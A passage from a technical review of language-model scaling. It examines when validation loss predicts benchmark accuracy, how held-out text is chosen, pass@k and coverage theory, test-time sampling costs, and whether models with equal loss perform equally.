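E₁|₀, the loss that remains on one kind of text however much a model trains on another, matters most for the value of new kinds of data. It stayed well above the loss a model could reach by training on the first kind directly, so no amount of web text would make a model as good at predicting code as training on code would. This was true even of SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, two general collections that seem much alike.

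The curves also held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumed that switching to a new dataset made no difference, the predicted loss was off by an average of 9.2 percent on HellaSwag answers and 24.8 percent on ARC-Easy answers. With a fitted curve and eight small models trained on the new dataset, the lowest errors were 1.2 percent on HellaSwag and 10.2 percent on ARC-Easy.

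Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied which design choices move these curves. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training), they compared models that differed in one respect at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Switching from a transformer, the usual design for language models, to the quite different Mamba design made little difference. Model size, the length of text that a model reads at once, and optimizer settings made almost none.

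Removing duplicates from the Pile, another large text collection, did not shift the curve. So a developer can probably keep using the old curve when adding more of the same sort of text, but needs a new one after changing the mix.

This experiment provides limited evidence because the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had at most 420 million parameters, and because they measured the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy. One group of Mamba models followed the fitted curve on ARC-Challenge without scoring better than chance, so a stable relation between two losses does not guarantee one between loss and accuracy.

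Some changes to the training data don't alter the relationship between validation loss and downstream accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares several ways of expanding the training data at several model sizes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve in validation bits per byte across all the methods and sizes. These methods may have changed the kind of text less than replacing web pages with code would.

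Bits per byte only partly solves the problem of comparing models with different tokenizers. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni et al., 2026) compared token models with models that read text one byte at a time, using the same held-out text for all of them. It also varied whether a model learned from the text alone or from a larger model's predictions. At one compute budget, the ordinary token model had the worst bits per byte of the six versions but still outscored all four byte models on most benchmarks.

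### Yandex's ranking test

Yandex found a sharper disagreement while choosing its model's learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the parameters, and batch size, the number of tokens used for each update. Its engineers trained smaller models, with about 5 and 10 billion parameters, and fitted formulas for the settings that gave the lowest loss on held-out documents from the training corpus.

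They checked the formulas with runs of 2 trillion tokens. Halving the predicted batch size and adjusting the learning rate raised the average benchmark score from 63.98 to 64.44 percent, which should not have happened if the predicted batch size was right. Ten benchmarks improved significantly, one got worse and 48 showed no significant change.

To find out whether the held-out text was to blame, the engineers ranked models by loss and by average benchmark score, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives these results:

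| Text used to measure loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking (%) | How Yandex chose the text |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 42 | Held out part of the training corpus |
| Code | 94 | Picked datasets that agreed with programming benchmarks |
| Benchmark data | 93 | Took text from benchmarks |
| Web pages | 87 | Picked relevant pages from several fields |

If the score is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, guessing would give 50 percent, so the usual held-out set did no better than chance.

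The high figures are partly circular. Yandex picked the code datasets because the loss on them agreed with programming benchmarks, so some of that agreement could be luck. The benchmark set contains the same kind of text as the tests, so loss on it may not reflect improvements in anything the tests leave out. The 87 percent figure for web pages is the most persuasive of the three because those pages are less like the tests, though Yandex selected them too. A cleaner check would choose the text using one group of models and benchmarks, then measure agreement on another group.

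Yandex's comparison also came from tuning training settings, not from adding data. Runs with slightly different settings can have nearly equal losses, so a small error can change their ranking. This may be why Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who looked at models across a wide range of losses, saw almost no effect of optimizer settings. But a developer judging a batch of new text often has the same difficulty as Yandex, because the runs with and without that text may differ in loss by only a few hundredths.

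The choice of held-out text changed how Yandex trained its model. The original held-out documents gave a learning rate of 0.00051. The selected sets gave different values, so the engineers averaged the predictions from the best of them and got 0.00082, about 60 percent higher. In a later test on 2 trillion tokens, the overall benchmark score was 68.61 percent with Yandex's baseline settings and 69.12 percent with the settings from the revised formulas. The average for programming fell from 81.98 to 80.73, even though code had shown the highest agreement in the ranking test.

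### Choosing better held-out text

One remedy is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answers of benchmark questions. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,050 models, using 25 training datasets and 14 model sizes up to 1 billion parameters. It measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the better benchmark score at the largest size. Measures of this kind can show progress while accuracy is still at chance. With them, the predictions were correct more than 80 percent of the time on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and HumanEval, using only 0.01 percent of the compute used for the largest models.

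On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, the probability of the right answer alone predicted the better dataset at small sizes more reliably than measures that also counted the wrong options. This is surprising because the final score depends on the gap between options. Some tests, such as SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, remained hard to predict with any measure.

This approach needs an answer key, and it covers only the questions that someone has written. Sun and colleagues tried to measure broader skills by creating new validation text in four steps:

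1. A language model reads benchmark questions and lists the concepts and kinds of reasoning they require.
2. A search program finds passages about each concept in a large web corpus.
3. A second language model discards passages that have little to do with the concept.
4. A language model rewrites the rest into new questions, explanations and worked solutions at several levels of difficulty.

They used 16 benchmarks in six domains, including knowledge, intermediate mathematics and code generation, to produce 86,102 text samples. For each domain they fitted a logistic curve from the loss on these samples to the average benchmark score. Across models of different designs, sizes and training mixes, the average squared error was 0.00151, which is a typical error of about 4 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to detect a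 2-point gain from extra data.

Sun and colleagues also tested simpler kinds of validation text in the knowledge domain. The typical error was about 2.6 points with the full method, 4.8 with the retrieved passages alone, and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and their correct answers filled in. This does not contradict the results in *DataDecide*, because Sun and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole sample, so the words of the question could outweigh the few tokens of the answer.

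Loss on the new validation text also kept nearly the same relation to benchmark scores before and after the halfway change in training mix, which had disrupted ordinary held-out loss. Because a language model wrote the new text, more synthetic training text could lower the loss on it by teaching a similar style. The steady relation suggests that any such effect was small in this run.

This test is also circular, because Sun and colleagues built the validation text from the same benchmarks they then used to judge it. They acknowledge this and say the text may inherit those benchmarks' gaps. As a partial check, they report that validation text built from all the intermediate mathematics benchmarks predicted scores in that domain and in others better than text built from a single mathematics benchmark. A stronger check would use benchmarks that were not used to write the text. They also calculated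 loss per token with each model's own tokenizer, so some differences between model families may come from the tokenizer.

### Using the loss on every token

Another approach is to keep the same held-out text but look at the loss on each token instead of the average. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 on each of ten tokens, while another has a loss of 0.1 on nine of them and 9.1 on the tenth. Both average 1.0. The second model gives the right token a probability of about 0.90 on nine of the tokens, so it would usually get those right. The first gives every right token a probability of about 0.37, so it is wrong wherever it gives another token a higher probability.

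In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a model's benchmark scores will change over the last 80 percent of training. Its inputs are the model's scores from the first 20 percent and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 held-out tokens. They trained the network on 144 public training runs, covering 24 of the *DataDecide* datasets, and tested it on other runs.

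Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from average loss. Hu and colleagues gave the curves an advantage by supplying the true average loss at each later point instead of a forecast. The network also correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the curves.

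Hu and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the improvement to replacing the fixed curve with a network that takes the early benchmark scores as input. The token probabilities account for the other 10 percent, or about 0.16 points of average error. They helped more on some tests, such as HellaSwag, where they cut the error from 0.92 points to 0.51. Giving the network the average probability instead raised the HellaSwag error to 1.79 points, and over all tasks it did no better than the benchmark scores alone.

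So averaging discards useful information, but on these tasks that information helped much less than a few early benchmark scores did. Most of the benefit comes from measuring accuracy itself, as with Krajewski and colleagues' direct accuracy laws. Developers who use the method therefore still have to run benchmarks. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, not on written answers or code.

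## Can more data improve the chance of a good answer faster than it improves loss?

In theory, more data can improve the chance of a good answer faster than it improves loss. A few examples to which a model assigns very low probability can keep its loss high, even though repeated sampling would find a good answer to most prompts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *The Coverage Principle*. But in one of their experiments, further training lowered the loss and made good answers harder to find.

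Small models take little compute to sample, so repeated sampling gives developers another reason to train them on much more text than usual, one unrelated to how fast a model learns.

### Several attempts at one question

In best-of-k sampling, a user draws k answers from a model, scores each with a checker such as a set of program tests, and keeps the best. If the checker is always right, the success rate is pass@k. When a model gives the right answers to a question a total probability of p,

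pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each draw has a probability p = 0.01 of being a good answer, 100 draws include at least one good answer 63 percent of the time. If p = 0.0001, 100 draws include one 1 percent of the time, and reaching 63 percent takes 10,000 draws. Sampling therefore helps little until the number of draws, k, is near 1/p.

Two models with the same loss can have very different pass@k. In an example adapted from *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025), a test has two questions with one right answer each. Model A gives the right answers probabilities of 1 and 0.01, while model B gives both a probability of 0.1.

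| Model | Average loss per answer | pass@1 (%) | pass@20 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.303 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 81.7 |
| B | 2.303 | 10.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 |

Model A is much better for someone who asks once, but model B is better for anyone who can sample eight or more answers and check them.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues use a measure that separates these two models, the coverage profile. With k for the number of draws,

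Cov_k = the probability that π_D(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ k.

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete response drawn from the training distribution. π_D(y|x) is the true probability of that response, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. Cov_k is the share of responses that the model gives at most 1/k of their true probability, so lower is better.

In the example, suppose the training distribution always contains the right answer. The ratios are then 1 and 100 for model A, and 10 and 10 for model B. Both models have the same excess loss, because it is the average logarithm of the ratios. Cov_20, the share of ratios that are at least 20, is 50 percent for A and zero for B.

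Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that good coverage is enough for best-of-k sampling to work. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M × ln(1/ε) draws bring the success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the rate for the reference responses. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, that takes 93 draws.

They also proved that coverage is necessary, in the sense that a model with poor coverage will fail on some task. Suppose a task's only right responses are those to which the model gives at most 1/(2k) of their reference probability. Each draw from the model is then at most 1/(2k) as likely to be right as a draw from the reference, so k draws from the model are at most half as likely to include a right response as one draw from the reference. This is a worst case, and a model with poor coverage overall may still do well on a task whose right responses it covers.

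The training data must also contain good answers. If one in ten of the data's responses to a prompt is right, the guarantee on the failure rate is ten times weaker and depends on coverage at a tenth as many draws. If the data contains no good answers to a kind of question, this argument gives no reason to expect that learning the data well will help with such questions.

### Why low loss guarantees little for long answers

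A low loss does guarantee some coverage:

Cov_k ≤ (total excess loss on a response) / (ln k − 1).

Suppose the excess loss is 0.02 per token. A 100-token response then has a total excess loss of 2, and the formula guarantees that with 1,000 draws the model leaves at most 34 percent of responses uncovered. For 1,000-token responses, the total is 20 and the bound exceeds 100 percent, which makes it uninformative. Lowering the bound to 34 percent would take about 10^26 draws. The held-out loss per token would be the same in both cases.

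The total excess loss sometimes has to grow with sequence length. Chen, Huang and colleagues constructed a simple family of next-token predictors for which, after training on n examples of T tokens each, the total excess loss is at least T/(4n) with probability at least one quarter.

A model can have a high loss and still cover most responses. Suppose there are two possible responses, and one occurs once in 1,000 cases. A training set of 500 examples will lack the rare response 61 percent of the time. A model that copies the training frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite, even though the uncovered response accounts for only 0.1 percent of cases. With 10,000 examples, the model gives the rare response at least half its true probability about 97 percent of the time. A missed response can add any amount to the loss, but it adds at most its share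 of the data to Cov_k.

### The coverage theorem

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* extends this reasoning to much richer models. It makes three main assumptions:

- The training set consists of n independent pairs of prompts and responses.
- Some model in the family under consideration matches the true distribution exactly.
- Training finds the model in the family that gives the training set the highest probability.

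Then, for k of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_k ≤ constant × (fine/ln k + coarse),

where

fine = the minimum over ε of [ln R(ε)/n + ε],

coarse = [ln R(c ln k) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

R(ε) measures how varied the family is. It is the number of reference models needed for every model in the family to be within ε of one of them in log-probability on every response. The constant c is small. The fine term depends on small differences between models, while the coarse term depends only on large ones.

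The proof shows that a model with poor coverage would fit the training set too badly for training to choose it:

1. If a model fails to cover some share of all responses, it will usually fail on a similar share of the training examples. Proving this only requires counting failures, so rough differences between models are enough. This step produces the coarse term.
2. On each of those examples, the model's log-probability is lower than the true one by roughly ln k or more.
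3. The model can make up ground on other examples by giving the responses that happen to be in the training set more probability than they deserve. The fine term limits how much it can gain this way.
4. The true distribution is in the family, and training chose the model with the best fit, so that model fits at least as well as the truth. Its penalty from step 2 therefore cannot exceed its gain from step 3. Dividing the gain by ln k gives the first part of the bound.

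The argument limits how far a model can beat the true distribution on the training set, but it doesn't have to limit how badly the model might do on a response it failed to learn. A bound on loss has to limit this, because one terrible prediction can dominate the average. Chen, Huang and colleagues know of no better general bound on total excess loss than roughly fine × ln W, where W is the largest possible ratio of true to model probability for a response. Each extra token can make that ratio larger, and in the linear next-token models they study, ln W grows in proportion to response length. Converting the loss bound into a coverage bound gives fine × ln W/ln k, and the theorem removes the ln W factor.

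"Faster" here means that it can take less data to guarantee good coverage than to guarantee a low total loss. Both bounds can shrink at the same rate as data grows, so doubling the data doesn't necessarily cut coverage failures by a larger factor than it cuts loss. For simple model families, classical statistics shows that the total excess loss eventually stops depending on answer length. But the amount of data needed to reach that point usually depends on length, so the advantage for coverage matters most when data is scarce relative to the length of the answers.

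The coverage bound can still depend on response length. In rich linear families, it depends on how many tokens in a response are hard to predict from the preceding text. If most are, good coverage requires at least as many examples as a response has tokens. Coverage failures can also grow with length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example and passes over the data once. Rescaling the updates removes this dependence, and Chen, Huang and colleagues speculate that Adam, a common training algorithm that also rescales its updates, has a similar benefit.

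The assumption that the model family contains the true distribution is harder to defend for real language models. Without it, more data may not help. Chen, Huang and colleagues give an example with two candidate models, only one of which covers every response. No matter how large the training set is, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the other model fits it best.

The theorem doesn't establish a residual gain either, because it doesn't compare models with equal loss.

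### Experiments on graphs

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had several layers of four nodes, and some nodes were dead ends. The model read a list of connections and wrote a path from start to finish. When several paths worked, the training data showed one of them, picked by a rule or at random.

One experiment used paths with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. In 94 percent of the graphs, only one path worked. In 5 percent, the path followed a rule that was too hard to learn from the 512,000 training examples, and in the remaining 1 percent, the training path was picked at random from 16. At the end of training, total excess loss was proportional to path length, but the coverage profile showed no dependence on path length.

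The hard graphs explain the difference. Half of their layers have two usable nodes. If a model guesses evenly at each of those layers, its excess loss on a hard graph is 2.8 with 8 layers and 8.3 with 24. But the hard graphs make up only 5 percent of the data, so they can add at most 5 percentage points to Cov_k. The researchers made these graphs unlearnable on purpose, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary text.

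In the other experiment, 90 percent of the graphs followed one rule and 10 percent followed the opposite rule. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. Every batch contained new examples, so longer training meant more data. The excess loss fell throughout, but coverage improved at first and then got worse.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the model can generate both candidate paths but cannot identify which rule applies. If it gives each path a probability of 50 percent, its loss is 0.693, and five draws find the right path 96.9 percent of the time. If it learns to give the common path 90 percent, its loss falls to 0.325, but five draws succeed only 94.1 percent of the time because it rarely samples the other path. A developer who judged the extra data by loss would overvalue it in this case.

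Developers can't calculate the coverage profile exactly, because they don't know the true probability of each response. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest comparing saved checkpoints in pairs instead. For each checkpoint, the developer counts the held-out responses to which another checkpoint assigns at least k times as much probability. The developer repeats this count against every other checkpoint, keeps the highest result, and selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, checkpoints selected this way had better pass@k than those with the lowest excess loss.

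Neither experiment used natural text or a large model. The researchers also did not train models on different amounts of data to compare how quickly loss and coverage improved, which would be the most direct test of the theory.

### Evidence from mathematics problems

Chen, Raventós and colleagues saw coverage fall in a real language model. They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark to answer without showing its working. Between the first and fourth epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.4 to 7.4 percent, while pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5 percent. The model had become more confident in its most likely answer to each problem, which was often wrong, so further samples tended to repeat the same mistake.

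This decline came from repeating a small fine-tuning set, not from adding new pretraining text. But Chen, Raventós and colleagues also estimated that, late in the first epoch, training on batches of the easiest unseen problems would have made the model less likely to succeed over many draws. So even new data can reduce coverage if it mainly makes the model more confident.

Many MATH answers are short numbers, so some of the successes in 256 draws were probably lucky guesses. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) warns of this problem and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the correct answers.

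Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward good answers that the model produces. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could carry out every step of a task but did not improve under reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on complete solutions made large gains possible. Loss may still help predict how well reinforcement learning will work. Kang and colleagues, cited by Qu, found that held-out loss and pass@k at large k both predicted results after reinforcement learning much better than accuracy before it did.

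For pretraining, the best measurements come from Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and fitted

−log pass@k = E₀ + C₀/C^α,

where C is training compute and the other constants depend on k. On GSM8K, α rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 24 percent of the reducible part of −log pass@k with one attempt and 58 percent with 10,000. The floor E₀ fell from about 2, which would cap accuracy at 13.5 percent, to zero.

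So pretraining improved the chance of finding a right answer among many attempts more steeply than the chance of getting it right on the first attempt. Compute includes both model size and data, so these figures don't give the effect of data alone. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also found that the probability a model gave to reference solutions predicted pass@k about as well as compute did. On GSM8K, the constants in that fit barely changed even when they used only models trained with up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target. Loss on suitable text may therefore remain a good guide to success with repeated sampling.

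Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a similar effect for data in a linear regression model, which is far simpler than a language model. The failure rate after k attempts falls as k^−β, and more training data raises β until it reaches a limit set by the share of very hard questions. A hundred times as many attempts cut failures tenfold when β = 0.5 and a hundredfold when β = 1. Levi advises putting resources into training until β is close to its limit, and then into more attempts.

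These results suggest that the value of a batch of text depends on how many answers the developer plans to draw per question. A developer who expects to draw 100, or to use reinforcement learning, should compare both the pass@100 and the loss of models trained with and without the text. None of the studies gives a rate for converting a small drop in loss, such as the 0.044 in the Chinchilla example, into a gain in pass@k.

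### Adding the cost of attempts to the scaling law

These comparisons treat attempts as free, but each attempt costs more with a larger model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this cost to the scaling law. They replaced loss on general text with the average of −log pass@k over the questions in a task, and added a term for the number of attempts:

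L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^γ.

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token in each of k attempts takes about 2Nk. With a fixed sampling budget C_inf, the number of attempts is

k = C_inf/(2N),

so doubling the model's size halves the number of attempts. If the training budget is also fixed, doubling the size halves the training tokens too. The best size is therefore the one at which

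a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b + γ × G/k^γ.

The left side is the benefit of making the model slightly larger, and the right side is the harm from having fewer training tokens and fewer attempts. The usual Chinchilla calculation leaves out the reduction in attempts and gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Including that reduction moves the optimum to a smaller model trained on more tokens.

The data term in this formula, B/D^b, does not contain k, so doubling the data for a model of fixed size lowers L by the same amount whether the user draws one answer or 100. The optimum moves because small models take little compute to sample, not because they learn faster from extra text.

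Roberts and colleagues also fitted a law that predicts pass@k directly. It converts loss into average accuracy with a logistic curve, then uses a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies between questions. This variation can change pass@k even when average accuracy stays the same. If a model has a 10 percent chance on every question, pass@20 is 87.8 percent. If it has a 20 percent chance on half the questions and none on the rest, pass@20 is only 49.4 percent.

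### Small models with many attempts

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. The eight tasks were LAMBADA, ARC-Easy, SciQ, OpenBookQA and four sets of simple questions written by language models. Both laws predict an optimum far above 20 tokens per parameter, including for training budgets well beyond the range of the checkpoints.

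The researchers tested the laws by fitting them to the 85 checkpoints from an existing collection and predicting the results of heavily overtrained models that they had trained themselves. The relative error was 2.8 percent for the law based on loss and 8.4 percent for the law based on accuracy. Both laws predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

They also compared the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one on each task, giving both the same training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 operations and the same sampling budget. The overtrained model won on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the overtrained model had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9 percent, while the Chinchilla-optimal model had 455 million and scored 27.3 percent.

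With that training budget, the 37-million-parameter model can train on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. It also gets about 27 attempts per question, while the 455-million-parameter model gets about two. On five of the other tasks, the Chinchilla-optimal model had 901 million parameters and got about five tokens per parameter and one attempt per question, so those comparisons don't include a model trained at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

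The large models were often better on each attempt. On OpenBookQA, the 37-million-parameter model scored higher than the 901-million-parameter model, 1.40 percent to 0.30 percent, because it had 24 times as many attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, those scores would mean a success rate per attempt of about 0.05 percent for the small model and 0.27 percent for the large one.

The scores are low because Roberts and colleagues calculated them from the probability of the exact reference answer, without giving the model options to choose from. They did not generate answers and check them. A user who samples 27 answers also needs a reliable way to recognise the right one, and the sampling budget does not include the work of checking.

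Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the training questions for three of the tasks. These are the pass@k results for the base models and for the models fine-tuned on the answers only, with the number of parameters in brackets:

| Task | Base: overtrained (%) | Base: Chinchilla-optimal (%) | Fine-tuned: overtrained (%) | Fine-tuned: Chinchilla-optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.40 (37M) | 0.30 (901M) | 2.60 (37M) | 0.38 (901M) |
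| SciQ | 1.20 (37M) | 0.22 (611M) | 66.80 (84M) | 57.60 (347M) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14 (149M) | 0.07 (611M) | 8.20 (37M) | 3.40 (455M) |

The overtrained models still did better, including when fine-tuning covered the questions as well as the answers. But the best number of tokens per parameter was somewhat lower than for the base models, which fits other evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. On SciQ, the ratio of the overtrained model's score to the other model's fell from more than five to 1.16. Roberts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or any model with more than a billion parameters.

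### How cheap sampling affects the price of data

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about overtraining because they compare models of different sizes at the same k, regardless of how much compute each attempt uses. In this comparison, moving away from the best balance of parameters and tokens for a given training budget always lowers pass@k, and heavy overtraining can waste most of the compute. The two papers are compatible because only Roberts and colleagues give smaller models more attempts.

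Once a developer has chosen a model's size, the low compute needed for sampling is therefore no reason to think that loss undervalues a new batch of text. It does matter to a developer who is still choosing the size and expects to sample heavily. At the training budget in the tests, a model with 37 million parameters trains on 24 times as many tokens as one with 901 million. This gives the developer a reason to buy more text, even if loss accurately measures how much each batch improves the model.

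## Do models with the same loss perform equally well?

Models with the same loss usually perform about equally well if they trained on similar text and went through the same post-training. There are exceptions even then, and if their post-training differs, their scores can be far apart. Comparing models at equal loss is the most direct test for a residual gain (accuracy above what the loss predicts), because loss can't explain a difference in their scores.

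### Equal loss, different skills

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced models with nearly the same loss but different skills. This is hard to do with ordinary text because nobody knows its lowest possible loss. So they generated artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probability of every token, and trained models until the loss was close to that minimum, which they call the saturation regime. Every model in this regime gives nearly the true probabilities, so all the losses are nearly equal.

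They used three kinds of text:

| Source of the text | Lowest possible loss | Downstream task |
|---|---|---|
| A random grammar that builds sentences as trees | 3.196 | Identify hidden labels in a sentence's tree |
| A hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces each token | 3.758 | Identify the unseen state at a given position |
| OPT, a family of language models, limited to 2,000 common tokens | 1.865 | Two standard tests of language understanding, QNLI and SST-2 |

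The models were trained to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Those trained on the grammar and OPT text were transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters, and those trained on the hidden Markov text were LSTMs, an older design. The researchers tested each model by either fine-tuning the whole model on the task or using a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its internal representations.

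Longer training helped even after the loss had stopped improving. A 41-million-parameter model trained on the grammar text kept getting better at identifying the hidden labels, and a 235-million-parameter model trained on the OPT text kept getting better at QNLI. Only the first result has error bars, which come from five repetitions of the probe.

Larger models also did better than smaller ones on all three kinds of text, at almost the same loss. The training method mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained some models with an extra objective meant to worsen their downstream performance without changing their pretraining loss. These models did worse than normally trained ones with the same design and loss.

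The result on longer training comes closest to showing a residual gain from extra data. The researchers could generate as much text as they liked, so a longer run could keep adding new sentences, and the improvement would not show up in the loss. But if a larger model outperforms a smaller one at the same loss, as the result on model size suggests, a developer who uses loss to choose between more data and more parameters will undervalue the parameters.

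### Why training might prefer the more useful model

A neural network can make the same predictions with many different parameter settings. For example, a large network would match a small one exactly if its spare parameters were set to zero. It would then have the same loss as the small network and do no better on downstream tasks. The large networks did better, so training must have produced a different solution. Liu and colleagues call training's tendency to produce such solutions an implicit bias, because the training objective does not specify it.

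Their explanation is that training favours flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Suppose someone adds independent random noise with variance s² to every parameter of a model at a minimum of the loss. For small s, the average rise in loss is about

½ × s² × trace(H),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If two models have the same loss but traces of 100 and 1,000, noise with s = 0.01 raises the first model's loss by 0.005 and the second's by 0.05. The first model is flatter.

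Stochastic gradient descent calculates each update from a small batch of text, so the updates are noisy. They stay noisy even when the model's predictions are perfect, because the text is still unpredictable. Liu and colleagues proved that this noise moves the model towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. This would explain why more training helps after the loss levels off, since the model can keep changing without its predictions improving.

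It is harder to explain why a flatter model should be more useful. In the experiments, flatness correlated strongly with downstream performance among models with the same loss. But Liu and colleagues proved a connection only for a simplified language of matching brackets, where the flattest model learns the most useful features. Their proof about noise is also limited, because it covers stochastic gradient descent, while they trained the models in their experiments with AdamW.

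The experiments also provide little evidence about benchmarks that a model answers directly. If one model gives each token the same probability as another model does, it also gives each answer the same probability, so the two get the same score on any test that ranks options or samples answers. Liu and colleagues found differences because they trained a classifier on the models' representations or fine-tuned the models.

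But the argument about equal predictions covers only text like the training text. Two models that agree on ordinary sentences may disagree on an unusual prompt. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. Differences that loss doesn't show may also matter to developers of chatbots and coding agents, who do a lot of post-training.

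### Evidence that loss is enough

Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They trained transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text from the same corpus, using the same tokenizer and architecture. Models with the same loss did equally well on downstream tasks, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more data. On this evidence, the residual gain from data is about zero.

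They also found that accuracy on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and then began to rise. The threshold remained when they used smoother scoring rules, so they don't think the scoring alone explains it, although Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had given that explanation for arithmetic. Two models with the same loss would still be on the same side of the threshold.

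*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares a range of language models by their average benchmark score and their average loss in bits per character, which is similar to bits per byte. The relation is nearly linear, so loss is a good general guide to how strong a model is. But very different models with the same loss can still score a few points apart.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* has more direct evidence about data. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of new text. They then extended the training text in two ways, by repeating it or by adding paraphrases that a small language model had written. To measure how much the added tokens were worth, they changed the data term in the scaling law:

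L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each repeated or paraphrased token relative to a new one. If η is 0.5, for example, 10 billion repeated tokens lower the loss as much as 5 billion new ones. As a developer adds more repeated or paraphrased tokens, η falls, so their total benefit has a limit.

The limits on what repetition and paraphrasing can add can be far apart. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion new tokens, or 20 per parameter, the paper's fitted constants imply that repetition can never be worth more than about 48 billion further new tokens, and paraphrasing no more than about 9 billion. Yet all the methods and model sizes fell on the same curve of benchmark accuracy against loss, as mentioned earlier, so a model that reached a given loss by training on repeated text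 did about as well as one that reached it with new text.

The result is based on text from only one corpus and paraphrases of it, and the largest model was small by current standards. Averaging over five benchmarks can also hide opposite changes on individual tests. The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Ni and colleagues, in which accuracy kept rising with repeated text while validation loss got worse. Overfitting probably explains the conflict. The Harvard and MIT researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to minimise validation loss, and their formula assumes that loss levels off as repetition continues. Ni and colleagues kept training after the loss had started to rise.

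### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Du and colleagues and *Bridging* each used a single corpus. Gadre and colleagues used three and found a smooth curve only within each one. Two models trained on different kinds of text may have equal loss on a held-out set even though one is better at prose and the other at code.

That can't explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose matched models trained on the same kind of text. The loss range is a better explanation. Their models had almost no excess loss left, so any remaining difference in skill had to come from something that loss doesn't measure. Models of real text still have substantial excess loss, about 0.36 out of 2.18 in the Chinchilla example. Differences in excess loss may matter so much more there that a small effect of flatness can't be distinguished from the scatter around the curve.

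If so, loss could become a worse guide to performance as models approach the lowest possible loss. In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered it too expensive to reach that point with real large-scale data. It is also hard to tell how close a model is. *Bridging* estimates the irreducible loss of its corpus at 1.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6, which is much wider than the effect most batches of data have on loss.

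Model size explains less of the disagreement. *Bridging* and Liu and colleagues tested models across similar ranges of size, but only Liu and colleagues found that larger models performed better at the same loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that size had almost no effect on how one loss relates to another. In ordinary training, a larger model usually has a lower loss, so a curve based on loss already includes most of the benefit of size. Near saturation, extra parameters can no longer lower the loss, so the curve does not include any further benefit they bring.

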